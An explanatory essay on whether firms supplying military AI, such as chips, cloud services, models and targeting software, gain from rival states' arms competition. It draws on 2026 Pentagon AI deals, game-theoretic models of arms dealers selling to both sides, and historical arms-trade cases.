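# Whether suppliers of AI capabilities gain from rival states' military competition

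## What AI suppliers sell and what counts as a gain

Suppliers of AI capabilities are the firms and states that provide militaries with chips, computing services, AI models, or weapons and software with AI built into them. Their customers often arm against a particular opponent, as the United States and China do, or India and Pakistan. Such pairs are rival states, whether or not they are at war. Arms makers have long been suspected of profiting from these rivalries, and technology companies now are too. They may profit, but large military sales don't prove it, because a rivalry that brings in orders can also close foreign markets, and some of the orders would have come anyway.

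The military market for commercial AI is young and growing fast. According to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 press release from the US War Department (also called the Department of Defense), eight companies have agreed to put their AI on the military's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. By then, more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used GenAI.mil, its five-month-old AI portal.

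### Chips, cloud computing, models and finished systems

Training and running AI models takes processing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips whose leading designer is the American company Nvidia. *When algorithms go to war*, a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the campaign group Privacy International, lists Nvidia with AMD, Cisco and IBM as makers of the hardware that modern warfare relies on. Militaries often get chips indirectly, inside a server or through a rented data centre, so a chip company's defence contracts are a poor guide to how many of its chips they use. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon covers its Nemotron AI models and not its chips, according to a person familiar with the deal who is cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

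Cloud computing is the rental of processing power and storage in a data centre that someone else owns. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sell it to the Pentagon. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, this lets the military run new AI systems in existing secure clouds without building infrastructure from scratch.

A model is the trained program that answers questions, summarises reports or writes code. OpenAI is a current supplier. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil in August 2026.

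Finished systems package these capabilities for commanders and soldiers to use. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known example. According to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. AI-equipped drones are also finished systems, though their makers, such as the Turkish company Baykar, look much more like ordinary arms manufacturers.

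These goods depend on one another. Maven used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and any such model needs a cloud and chips. One military order can therefore pay several suppliers, but one can lose the work while another keeps it. Palantir kept the Maven programme after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, but the work moved to other companies' models within months, as an official told Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

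### Unit cost, copying and cutting off

These goods differ commercially in what one more unit costs to make, whether the buyer can copy it, and whether the seller can cut off access after the sale. The table below lists models in two rows because some stay on machines the supplier controls, while others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their learned parameters and run them.

| Product | Cost of one more unit | Can the buyer copy it? | Can the seller cut it off later? |
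|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High: materials and factory time | Not without a chip industry | Hardly, except by refusing further chips and support |
| Cloud computing | Moderate: machines and electricity | No | Yes, at once |
| Model hosted by its supplier | Very low, apart from the compute to run it | In part, through distillation | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Almost nothing | Yes | No |
| Targeting software | Low for the code, high for installation | With difficulty | In part, by ending updates and support |
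| Drones | High: materials and factory time | Sometimes, by taking one apart | Hardly, except by refusing parts and updates |

The profit on an extra sale depends on what it costs to supply. A chip company must make every chip it sells, and when factories are full, selling to an army leaves fewer chips for other customers. A company that sells access to an AI model has already paid to train it, so serving another customer costs little beyond the compute. Finished software falls between the two. According to Palantir's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), installation costs are high, and winning a customer has often meant months of trial work at little or no charge. These costs come at the start, while revenue arrives over the life of the contract.

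Whether a supplier can make another sale depends on whether others can copy its model. An army with an open-weight model can adapt it and install it on as many machines as it likes, and the supplier earns only from any support or hardware it sells alongside. A supplier can prevent this by hosting the model, but someone could still distill it by training a new model on its outputs until the new one has much of the same ability.

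The power to cut off a service gives the seller leverage, but it also gives the buyer a reason to look elsewhere. That power is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a supplier that installs its model on a military's own closed network may be able to withhold updates but not access the running copy. Some buyers, such as middle powers, have few alternatives. They can try to build military AI at home, but they still need foreign chips, models and cloud services to do it, according to an essay in Tech Policy Press. The Pentagon has more choice. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, Vincent reported.

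### What a supplier may gain and lose

Sales are the most visible gain and the easiest to overrate. Arms revenue is a company's sales of military goods and services before costs are deducted, and an announced agreement does not count as revenue yet. The Pentagon did not disclose any payments when it published its list of AI companies in May 2026, and an official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the companies had no formal contract yet.

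Rivalry can also raise prices, because a state that fears falling behind will pay more to be served now. How much more depends on its outside option, which is what it has left if it refuses the seller's offer. Western sanctions, for example, have pushed Russia to find new sources of advanced components, and the new suppliers charge more, according to *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Part of the higher price presumably covers the sellers' risk and trouble, so not all of it is profit. The Pentagon is trying to keep its alternatives open. When it announced its eight suppliers, it promised an architecture that prevents "AI vendor lock". A model company with seven competitors for the same work will find it hard to charge a premium, even if the customer fears falling behind.

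Suppliers may also gain political influence, which is harder to measure. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, finds that the Pentagon's AI spending goes increasingly to a handful of technology firms, and traces their growing influence on policy. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, suggests that strategic competition could put governments under pressure to support the AI market if investors lose confidence. That support could greatly benefit even companies that sell nothing to the military.

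However, customers may not pay. Ukraine spent the equivalent of 40 per cent of its economic output on its military in 2025, and SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) linked further growth in that spending to a large European Union loan. A supplier to such a state therefore also depends on the state's lenders. Even solvent customers can cancel. Many of Palantir's contracts let the customer end them at will, and the company warns investors that a default on a large contract could leave it short of cash.

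Suppliers may lose foreign markets. A supplier's own government may use export controls to forbid sales to the rival, and the rival may shut the supplier out in return. Third countries may also avoid the supplier. Bego describes governments that want "sovereign" AI, under their own control, even if it costs more or is less mature, and she advises companies to rehearse the sudden loss of a foreign market.

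A supplier's own government can also retaliate against it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American firm, and the defence secretary declared that no military contractor could do business with it, according to Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*. Anthropic went to court. Companies that accept the military's terms can face opposition from their own staff. Hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work.

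States and private firms count the loss from a better-armed enemy differently. A state that sells targeting software abroad may later face an opponent that uses it, but a private company seldom suffers that harm itself. Economists call harm to someone outside a sale an externality, and here the outsider is the buyer's rival. The harm does not appear in the seller's accounts, and it may even help the seller if the rival responds by buying software too.

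### The comparison with a world without rivalry

What decides whether a supplier has gained is the difference between two totals:

*gain from rivalry = profit with the rivalry − profit the supplier would have made without it*

A supplier's profit with the rivalry and its profit without it must both cover the whole business, including civilian sales. Suppose a cloud company makes a profit of $10 billion a year, including $2 billion from its own country's military. Without the rivalry, that military would buy half as much, and the company would make $1 billion less from it. But the company could also sell to civilian customers in the rival state and make another $3 billion, which would bring its profit to $12 billion. The rivalry therefore lowers its annual profit by $2 billion, even though it doubles its military business.

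Nobody can observe the second total, and it is unusually hard to estimate for AI because civilian and military demand have been growing at the same time. According to Bego, the large American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025 alone, and they would have built much of that for civilian customers anyway. Palantir's share price doubled in the year to March 2026, which the Reuters report attributed to its government contracts. But 46 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from commercial customers, so the share price is not a reliable measure of what it gained from rivalry. Some government demand also has nothing to do with rivalry between states. Palantir began in 2003 with software for counterterrorism, and armies would want help with paperwork even when tensions were low.

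Measuring suppliers' gains also depends on the starting date. Cold War military contracts paid for much of the early work on semiconductors and the internet, so today's AI suppliers might not exist without the past century's rivalries, but that is of little use for judging them. It is more practical to take the companies as they are and consider how their profits would change if the present rivalries eased or intensified.

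According to SIPRI, the world's states spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025, or 2.5 per cent of global output. That was 2.9 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation, the eleventh annual rise in a row, and 41 per cent more than a decade earlier. Several of the fastest increases were in states with a rival nearby.

| State | Military spending in 2025 | Real change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
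| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% |
| China | $336 billion | +7.4% |
| Taiwan | $18.2 billion | +14% |
| Russia | $190 billion | +5.9% |
| Ukraine | $84.1 billion | +20% |
| India | $92.1 billion | +8.9% |
| Pakistan | $11.9 billion | +11% |
| Algeria | $25.4 billion | +11% |
| Morocco | $6.3 billion | +6.6% |

For some of these states, rivalry leads directly to orders for suppliers. Pakistan ordered aircraft and missiles from China after a short conflict with India in May 2025, and those orders account for much of its increase. The American figure fell mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year, but US investment in weapons meant to deter China kept rising.

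These military spending totals are far larger than the market open to AI suppliers. They include salaries, pensions and other benefits, fuel and construction. Weapons usually make up less than half of the spending, which is why SIPRI discourages calling it "arms spending", and AI makes up even less.

### Selling to both rivals or to one

Two-sided supply means one supplier provides military goods to both rivals. Suppose a company sells drones to two neighbouring states. Each sale to one gives the other a reason to buy, and the company can fill both orders. People usually have this arrangement in mind when they accuse arms dealers of feeding a conflict.

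Most AI companies, by contrast, are exclusive suppliers, which sell to one rival and not to the other. All eight companies on the Pentagon's list are American, and the War Department announced that it and the companies share a belief in American leadership in AI. Palantir went further in April 2026, when it published a 22-point manifesto calling on engineers to help preserve the advantage of the United States and its allies over their adversaries (Fortune, 2026).

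An exclusive supplier can still profit from the rival, but only indirectly. If a Pentagon purchase leads China to buy more military AI, Chinese companies get that order. The American supplier benefits only when China's response, or the fear of one, leads the Pentagon to buy more. Fear may be enough, which gives the supplier a commercial reason to stress the threat. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said "we are at war with China" as the company reported record revenue, according to The Stack. The remark shows how closely a rival can figure in the business of a company that sells nothing to it. It isn't evidence that such talk raises sales, and Sankar may well believe what he said.

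A supplier that sells to only one side also gives up the rival's market, often for civilian goods as well as military ones. The rival may still get the technology, because distributors can resell chips and either side can download an open-weight model, whichever government its maker favours.

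## Formal models of selling weapons to rivals

How much a supplier loses by refusing to sell to one side depends on how much that side would have paid, which in turn depends on how well armed its rival is. Economists have studied this problem with game theory, mostly for sellers of conventional or nuclear weapons. The main models have no civilian customers, and weapons in them are useful only against the rival, so all of the profit counts as a gain from rivalry. The models are therefore a poor guide to how much a chip or cloud company earns from an arms race, but they are more useful for finding out what the gain depends on.

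### One dealer and two buyers

Vesperoni (2014), in *War profiteering*, models a dealer who cares only about money and two buyers who dispute resources worth 1 in total. The dealer makes each buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a set number of weapons for a set payment. A buyer who refuses gets no weapons, because there is no other seller. Each weapon costs the dealer a fixed amount to supply.

A contest success function, a formula that turns each side's weapons into its share of the resources, then settles the dispute. Vesperoni requires three things of it. The two shares can't add up to more than the whole, a side's share rises with its own weapons and falls with its rival's, and it doesn't matter which side is which. One simple function that meets these conditions is:

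*share = (1 + own weapons) / (2 + both sides' weapons)*

The 1 can stand for the forces each side has already. Suppose the dealer offers each buyer, A and B, three units.

| Who buys | A's share | B's share | A keeps after paying | B keeps after paying | Dealer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

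If only A buys, its share rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so it will pay up to 0.3. If both buy, the weapons cancel out and each share stays at 0.5. Each buyer still pays 0.3, because its share would fall to 0.2 if only its rival bought. After paying, each is left with 0.2, compared with 0.5 if there were no dealer. The dealer earns 0.6 minus the cost of producing six units.

Neither buyer can avoid this loss by refusing alone. If the dealer charges slightly less, say 0.29, each buyer does better by buying, whether or not the other does. It keeps 0.51 instead of 0.5 if the other refuses, and 0.21 instead of 0.2 if the other buys.

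Vesperoni's main theorem concerns contest success functions that he calls exhaustive, in which the two buyers' shares always add up to the whole. With any such function, the dealer never arms just one side. It arms both if weapons are cheap enough to produce and neither if they aren't.

The proof is short. Write *s(q, 0)* for the share of a buyer with *q* weapons against an unarmed rival. A sole buyer pays *s(q, 0) − ½*, the improvement on an even split. When both buy, each pays the difference between its share and what it would have had if it had refused. The two shares add up to 1, and a buyer who refuses is left with whatever its armed rival doesn't take. If A is offered *a* weapons and B is offered *b*, the dealer's total receipts are therefore:

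*1 − [1 − s(a, 0)] − [1 − s(b, 0)] = [s(a, 0) − ½] + [s(b, 0) − ½]*

The right-hand side is the sum of what the dealer would get from A and from B if each were its only customer. If selling to one is worthwhile, so is selling to the other. In the example, if a unit costs 0.04 to produce, the most profitable order is three units per buyer, and the dealer makes 0.18 on each buyer, or 0.36 in all. If a unit costs more than 0.25, no order covers its cost, so the dealer sells nothing.

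In Vesperoni's proof, two buyers pay exactly as much together as they would pay separately, and if their orders are the same size, each pays the same whether or not the other buys. The dealer gains a second customer but can't charge either of them extra. The proof therefore doesn't support his explanation of the theorem, which is that a buyer will pay more when its opponent is armed, so the dealer gains by playing the two off against each other.

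Most AI companies sell to one side only. If the law bars the dealer from selling to B, the dealer loses half its profit. B may then get weapons elsewhere, which changes what A will pay. In the example, A would pay 0.30 for three units if B had none, 0.33 if B had one, 0.30 if B had three and 0.21 if B had eight. A modest build-up by B raises the price, but a large one lowers it, because three units do little against an opponent who is far ahead. Even if the dealer sells A a bigger order, at a unit cost of 0.04 its best profit is 0.10 when B has eight units, compared with 0.20 when B has three. The figures depend on the contest success function, but the example shows that an exclusive supplier doesn't always gain when its customer's rival arms.

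The buyers' loss is also larger than the dealer's gain. At a unit cost of 0.04, the buyers together lose 0.60 and the dealer makes 0.36. The other 0.24 is spent producing weapons that don't change the balance between the buyers. Vesperoni shows that some waste of this kind always occurs when the function is exhaustive. He considers that assumption reasonable for an arms race without fighting, but less so for a war, which may destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over.

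### When arming one side pays better

The theorem can fail when a third party also has a claim on the resources, because the buyers' shares then no longer add up to the whole. In Vesperoni's simplest case, an unarmed buyer gets nothing, and a buyer with any weapons defeats the third party. A sole buyer wins everything and pays 1 for the smallest possible order. If there are two equally armed buyers, each gets half and pays 1/2. The dealer's revenue is the same either way, but it has to produce twice as many weapons to arm both, so it sells to only one.

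Arming B doesn't help the dealer here because A's outside option is already zero, so the dealer can charge A the full value of what A wins. The dealer only wants its customers to take as much as possible from the third party with as few weapons as possible.

When the third party is harder to beat, whether the dealer arms one side or both depends on returns to scale. Suppose a buyer's fighting strength is the square of its weapons, so that doubling its arsenal makes it four times as strong, and the third party has a fixed strength of 1. A single buyer with four units wins 16/17 of the resources, or 0.94. Two buyers with two units each win 8/9 between them, or 0.89, so the dealer earns more by giving all four units to one side. But if strength is the square root of weapons, a single buyer wins only 0.67, while two buyers win 0.74 together, and the dealer prefers to arm both. Vesperoni proves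 that in this type of contest the dealer arms one side when returns are increasing and both when they are diminishing.

He also describes a contest in which the two buyers fight each other while a neutral third party gains. The more the buyers arm, the less they have between them, and he concludes that the dealer should always arm only one. But his proof counts only one buyer's payment when both buy. Counting both, selling one unit to each side brings in 0.100, while selling two units to a single buyer brings in 0.095. With six units, selling to a single buyer brings in more, 0.133 against 0.111. Arming one side is therefore better for the dealer only when weapons are cheap enough to sell in large orders.

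Rivalry can also make exclusivity more valuable. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) models a seller who advises two competing buyers on which action to take. In an exclusive sale, only one of them gets the right advice. In the paper's benchmark case, exclusive sales are worth more when the buyers compete more fiercely. If the buyers did each other no harm, the seller would give good advice to any buyer worth serving. But buyers must have reason to follow the advice, which sometimes forces the seller to advise both correctly. Advice is arguably closer than weapons are to what an AI model provides, but the paper's buyers are competing in a market rather than fighting a war.

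### Payment for not selling

A seller can also make money from buyers who receive nothing. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller with one object and several possible buyers, each of whom values owning the object and is harmed if another buyer gets it. A buyer can't avoid that harm by staying out of the sale, and the seller can respond to a refusal with whatever outcome is worst for that buyer.

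The seller announces in advance that if one buyer refuses to take part, the object will go to whichever other buyer would harm it most. Each buyer will then pay to avoid its own worst outcome. The most the seller can collect is:

*revenue = sum of each buyer's worst possible harm + the larger of (a) zero and (b) the highest value, among the buyers, of owning the object minus the harm this does to everyone else*

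If two buyers each value a weapon at 10 and would each suffer harm of 15 if the other had it, the seller earns more by keeping the weapon than by selling it. Each buyer pays 15 to keep it from the other, so the seller collects 30. An ordinary sale to one buyer would bring in only 25, with 10 for having the weapon and 15 for denying it to the rival. After collecting the 30, the seller still keeps the weapon, because selling it would give one buyer 10 in value but cause the other 15 in harm.

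If the harm is only 4, the seller's two threats are worth 8 in total, and a sale adds 6 (the owner's value of 10 minus the harm of 4). The seller therefore sells to one buyer for 14. The other buyer pays nothing because it suffers the harm anyway. The seller does best by not selling when a weapon harms the other side more than it benefits its owner.

These figures assume that the seller knows what each buyer wants and fears, but Jehiel and colleagues also work out a case in which it doesn't. Two buyers each have a private value for the object between 0 and 1, and each would do the other a harm, also between 0 and 1, by getting it. The seller's best plan is to make every buyer pay at least 3/8, even one with no chance of getting the object, and to sell only to a buyer whose value is above 3/4. Without the harm, that threshold would be 1/2. The seller therefore sells less often, but its expected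 revenue is about 1.11, compared with about 0.42 if neither buyer could harm the other.

The motivating case was Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal, including 176 intercontinental missiles, when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these weapons, but both feared that Ukraine might sell them or their nuclear material to other countries, particularly in the Middle East. Ukraine agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began to dismantle the arsenal. The United States first pledged $175 million. In 1994 it provided $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling, and President Clinton added $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. The United States also rewarded China for agreeing not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries by lifting a year-old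 embargo on satellite exports to China.

Ukraine's case fits the model only loosely. By one estimate, a working arsenal would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year, so it had good reason to disarm even without payment. Some of the money it received also went toward dismantling the weapons. Jehiel and his co-authors claim only that their result adds an economic element to Ukraine's strategy.

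The same method works in the example with three units on offer. Suppose the dealer tells A and B that if either refuses to pay, it will arm the other. A buyer who refuses would be left with 0.2, so each will pay 0.3 to keep the even split. The dealer collects 0.6 and delivers nothing. The dealer could instead promise A that it won't arm B, and threaten to arm B alone if A refuses. A would then pay 0.6 for its three units, since its share would be 0.8 with the deal and 0.2 without it. All three arrangements bring in the same amount, but they have different costs.

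| Arrangement | Received | Production cost at 0.04 a unit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm both sides | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Arm A and promise not to arm B | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Arm neither and charge both | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

A dealer can also threaten to sell more weapons than it would want to produce if it never has to deliver them. If the rival had eight units, a buyer would be left with 0.1, so the fee rises to 0.4 each. But a dealer whose government forbids it to sell to B can't make this threat to A, so it receives 0.3 again. An American AI company under export controls is in this position. It is an exclusive supplier, but it can't charge for exclusivity because its customer already knows that it won't sell to the other side.

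### Threats, promises and the buyers' means

To be paid for not selling, the dealer needs the buyers to believe both its threat to arm a rival if they refuse to pay and its promise not to sell if they do pay. The threat is fairly easy to believe. If B refuses, A will still pay 0.3 for weapons that cost 0.12 to produce, so the dealer profits from arming A. The promise is harder to believe because, once A and B have both paid, the dealer can still sell A three units for another 0.3. B can foresee this, so it has little reason to pay.

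Ukraine could solve this problem by destroying its weapons. A dealer that can produce more doesn't have that option, so it needs a treaty, a reputation or a government to hold it to its promise. Selling to both sides requires no such promise. In the example, A will pay 0.3 for its three units even if it is certain that B is about to get the same. This may be one reason why selling to both sides is the more familiar way to profit from a conflict.

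Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, give an example in which two established firms would each lose the same amount if a newcomer won a licence. A seller who can charge both firms for keeping the newcomer out collects the sum of their losses. A seller who can charge only the winner of the licence collects half that sum. They also describe a market in which owners can't commit to future actions and can resell the object until a deadline. In that market, the final owner is the same whoever had the object first. A supplier that can't control resale may therefore have little say over who ends up with its goods, even if it picks its customers carefully.

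Arms contracts raise a similar problem over time. Levine, Sen and Smith model buyers who look ahead in *The Economics of the International Arms Trade*. The supplier's credibility is then crucial, both when it threatens an embargo and when it promises further supplies.

The dealer also needs customers with money. In the example, each buyer pays the dealer more than it has left at the end. Suppose each has only 0.1 to spend and can't borrow. Selling a buyer three units for 0.1 would lose money, because they cost 0.12 to produce. The dealer does best by selling each buyer half a unit for 0.1, which cuts its total profit from 0.36 to 0.16. The buyers may fear each other as much as before, but the dealer can't earn more from that fear because they have no more to spend.

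Credit can help, but then the buyer may not pay. Vesperoni points out that weapons can make a customer strong enough to refuse payment, though he leaves this out of his model. *Trading Arms With the Enemy* (Malizard and Pietri, 2017) examines the case where a state sells weapons to its own enemy. Nobody enforces the contract, so either side can back out when the weapons are due. The buyer backs out if the price is higher than the value of what the weapons would win for it, and the seller backs out if the weapons would make it lose more than the value of the goods it could produce with the money.

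If the weapons would shift 10 units of disputed wealth from the seller to the buyer, the buyer will pay at most 10. If the seller can turn each unit of payment into 1.25 units of civilian goods, it gains at any price above 8, so the two can agree on 9. If it can produce only 0.8 units, it needs at least 12.5, and there is no deal. Malizard and Pietri conclude that such a sale can be rational if the seller has both better weapons and a more productive civilian economy than the buyer, and that the seller then always gets the larger part of the gain. A private company selling to its own country's rival doesn't bear the military loss itself, so governments have reason to forbid sales that would profit their companies.

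Finally, the buyers must fail to cooperate. If A and B could agree to refuse the dealer's offers, each would keep 0.5 instead of 0.2, so an arms control treaty would save them exactly what the dealer takes. But each would be tempted to cheat as soon as the dealer offered a small discount. Jehiel and his co-authors found the same weakness in agreements to stay away from the auction in their model. If everyone else stays away, a single buyer can return and buy the object for slightly less than its value to that buyer.

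Agreements among buyers are more robust when the buyers can pay each other to keep them. The buyers can then improve on any outcome the seller arranges, unless one of them values the object far more than anything else at stake. A seller who expects such an agreement can still design a sale that tempts some buyers to break it. The authors thought it likely that the United States and Russia would cooperate over Ukraine's weapons, but found it hard to imagine the United States credibly paying Middle Eastern states not to buy them.

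### Competing sellers

All of these gains shrink when a buyer can go to another dealer. Suppose a second dealer offers identical weapons, also at a cost of 0.04 a unit. If the first charges 0.3 for three units, the second can take the customer by charging 0.29. The first can then charge 0.28, and so on until the price reaches 0.12, where neither makes any profit. Even if the buyers remain just as hostile to each other, a buyer who refuses one dealer can get weapons from the other, so the threat of arming its rival can't make it pay more than the other dealer's price.

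Competition between dealers doesn't reduce the number of weapons sold. If A and B can buy as much as they like at 0.04 a unit, each buys 5.25 units, compared with the three that a single dealer would have sold to each.

| | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons sold to each side | 3 | 5.25 |
| Each buyer pays | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Each buyer keeps | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Total profit of the dealers | 0.36 | 0 |

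The buyers are better off than with a single dealer, but a larger arms race uses up much of what they save from the lower price. Banerjee and Hirao (1995), in *Consumption Externalities and Product Quality*, model two rival nations that buy from several arms producers whose products differ. More intense competition among the producers leads both nations to arm more, and if the two nations have the same demand, neither is any better off. A simple contest in which each side's share is its own weapons divided by the total shows how this can happen. Each side spends a quarter of the disputed resources on weapons whatever their price, so if the price halves, both arsenals double. Sellers can thus sell more weapons in an arms race and still make no profit.

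In *The arms trade and arms control*, Levine and Smith (1995) model a world arms trade in which a few competing suppliers sell to many buyers. The suppliers care about both profits and the security consequences of their sales, and the buyers worry about their regional rivals. Levine and Smith work out the result for several market structures, then assess a proposal for the suppliers to form a cartel, tax arms exports and distribute the proceeds to the recipients. Suppliers would need a cartel because a state that refuses a sale on its own may lose the money without making anyone safer, if another supplier takes the order.

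Real weapons are seldom identical, so sellers can charge somewhat more than production costs. Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, in *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict*, model many firms that sell different weapons to pairs of regional rivals. Each firm's export price is a fixed mark-up on the cost of producing one more unit, and the mark-up depends on how readily buyers will switch to another weapon. A worse conflict between the rivals can bring in more orders, but it doesn't raise the price. The mark-up also has to cover research and development, and because firms can enter the market freely, high profits should attract more firms.

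A supplier can keep part of its advantage if it commits to its terms before its competitor does. Lucier and Saxena (2025), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design for Competing Sellers*, study two sellers of identical products and a single buyer. In some cases, two competing sellers earn nothing where a monopolist could take the buyer's entire gain. However, under fairly general conditions, a seller who commits first can secure at least a quarter of a monopolist's revenue by including a lottery in its offer. No method can guarantee it more than about 37 per cent. *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods* (2026) studies products that are similar but not identical, such as software. A buyer may prefer one program's features but still choose the other if it is cheap enough. Neither paper includes a military rival, so they bear only on how much competition between suppliers lowers the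 price.

The nuclear market provides some historical evidence. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) traced sales of reactors and of plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and concluded that buyers have almost always had more than one seller to choose from. Even a buyer who negotiates with only one supplier benefits from competition, because the supplier knows that others are available. Suppliers competed by offering lower prices, better technology and looser conditions on its use.

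In the 1950s, India skilfully used competition between nuclear suppliers to get better terms. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to build India a research reactor, the head of India's nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later made sure the Americans knew what the Soviet Union could offer. According to Gheorghe, India got better financing, technology and terms from Washington than Moscow would have given it. India also played Western suppliers off against each other. France had proposed a reactor, and India told the other Western suppliers enough about the talks to keep them interested. Britain then supplied a better design and gave India more control over the technology.

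The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union helped India here, because each feared leaving the market to the other. But the superpowers also sold nuclear technology to gain influence and keep some control over its use, so generous terms don't prove that competition had eliminated a commercial profit. Gheorghe measures the spread of nuclear technology, not the suppliers' earnings.

Suppliers eventually limited the competition. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel that gave up sales to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It restricted sales of the most sensitive plants and tightened the terms for reactors. Seven of the ten states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014 did so before the group existed.

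Such cartels are hard to keep together. Garcia-Alonso and Levine (2007), in *Arms Trade and Arms Races*, discuss the collective-action problem that suppliers may all want export controls but struggle to establish them together. Levine and Smith (2000), in *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation*, find that controls can calm a regional arms race but can also give a buyer more reason to make its own weapons. If the buyer succeeds, its outside option improves permanently, and suppliers may not regain its business by lifting the controls.

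Gheorghe adds that cartels are hardest to form when the great powers are most hostile to each other, since each then has reason to undermine the other's controls. Intense rivalry between small states gives suppliers customers, but if the supplier states are also intense rivals, they find it harder to agree to limit sales, and without such an agreement customers can bargain the price down.

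## Historical cases of arms sellers supplying both sides

In theory, a dealer can profit from arming both sides if it has no competitors, but competing dealers earn little. Many sellers have armed both sides, but most had competitors, and hardly any left accounts showing what they earned.

### How these cases come to light

Vesperoni follows his theorem about arming both sides with examples from the late Middle Ages to recent times. During the Dutch revolt against Spain, Liège gunmakers sold to both sides. In the Spanish Civil War, the German firm Rheinmetall-Borsig supplied the Nationalists, whom Nazi Germany supported, and also supplied the Republicans through a Greek dealer. Vesperoni concludes that profit has often driven the arms trade, because a seller with political aims would supply only the side it preferred.

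The list can't show how common such sales are, since he chose cases in which both sides had bought from the same supplier. He acknowledges that during the Cold War states sold weapons almost exclusively to their allies. The list also can't show whether selling to both sides pays, because that would require a comparison with similar sellers who supplied only one side, and books about war profiteers rarely cover them.

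The inference about motives is also weak when the seller is a state. In one of Vesperoni's own examples, the United States sold comparable amounts of arms to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel to maintain a balance of power in the Middle East. Russia later armed both Armenia and Azerbaijan, and money was not its only motive either.

Arms sales are much easier to document than profits. Observers can count tanks on battlefields and in parades, but records of production costs, commissions and bribes stay in company files, if anyone keeps them. SIPRI's arms-trade database, a common source for histories of recent wars, assigns each type of weapon a standard value, so a gift counts as much as a sale. In its 1987 yearbook, SIPRI warns that these values don't correspond to the prices buyers paid. Failed sellers are even harder to trace, because a broker who lost money on a single shipment may leave no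 records, while a company that armed two empires for decades leaves contracts and letters. The surviving records therefore probably make the business look more profitable than it was.

### Private arms makers before 1914

Krupp in Germany, Armstrong in Britain and Remington in the United States all sold weapons to both Russia and the Ottoman Empire, which were rivals throughout the nineteenth century. Vesperoni cites Grant's *Rulers, guns, and money* (2007), a history of the arms trade in the age of imperialism, for this example. Orders from their own armies no longer kept such firms in business, so they looked abroad. Grant argues that they pursued their own commercial interests while persuading their governments that arms sales brought national prestige.

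William Armstrong was a cautious businessman, but he accepted risky foreign customers such as the Ottomans because profits abroad could be very high. When the Ottomans demanded a penalty clause for late delivery, he obtained a matching one for late payment, which he thought more likely.

The German army helped Krupp sell weapons to the Ottoman Empire. After losing the war of 1877–78 against Russia, the Ottomans brought in German officers to reform their forces. Colmar von der Goltz, who led the mission from 1883 to 1895, recommended German weapons at the Sultan's court, and orders to Krupp and the rifle maker Mauser grew. He and his colleagues warned of a probable Russian attack and urged the Ottomans to fortify the straits with Krupp guns. The Ottomans' own commissions had not treated large arms purchases as urgent, and the treasury could barely afford them. This is a fairly clear case of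 fear of Russia winning orders for Krupp, which had also armed Russia. But Goltz had military reasons for his advice, and the Ottoman officials who backed German suppliers seem to have acted more from conviction than for bribes.

American manufacturers also had orders from both empires. In April 1877, when the war began, the newspaper report *Russian and Turkish Orders for War Material* described large orders from both for small arms and cartridges. Russia had also bought rifle-making machinery from Colt and was already using it to make large numbers of its own rifles. Colt was paid for the machines, but they reduced Russia's need to import rifles.

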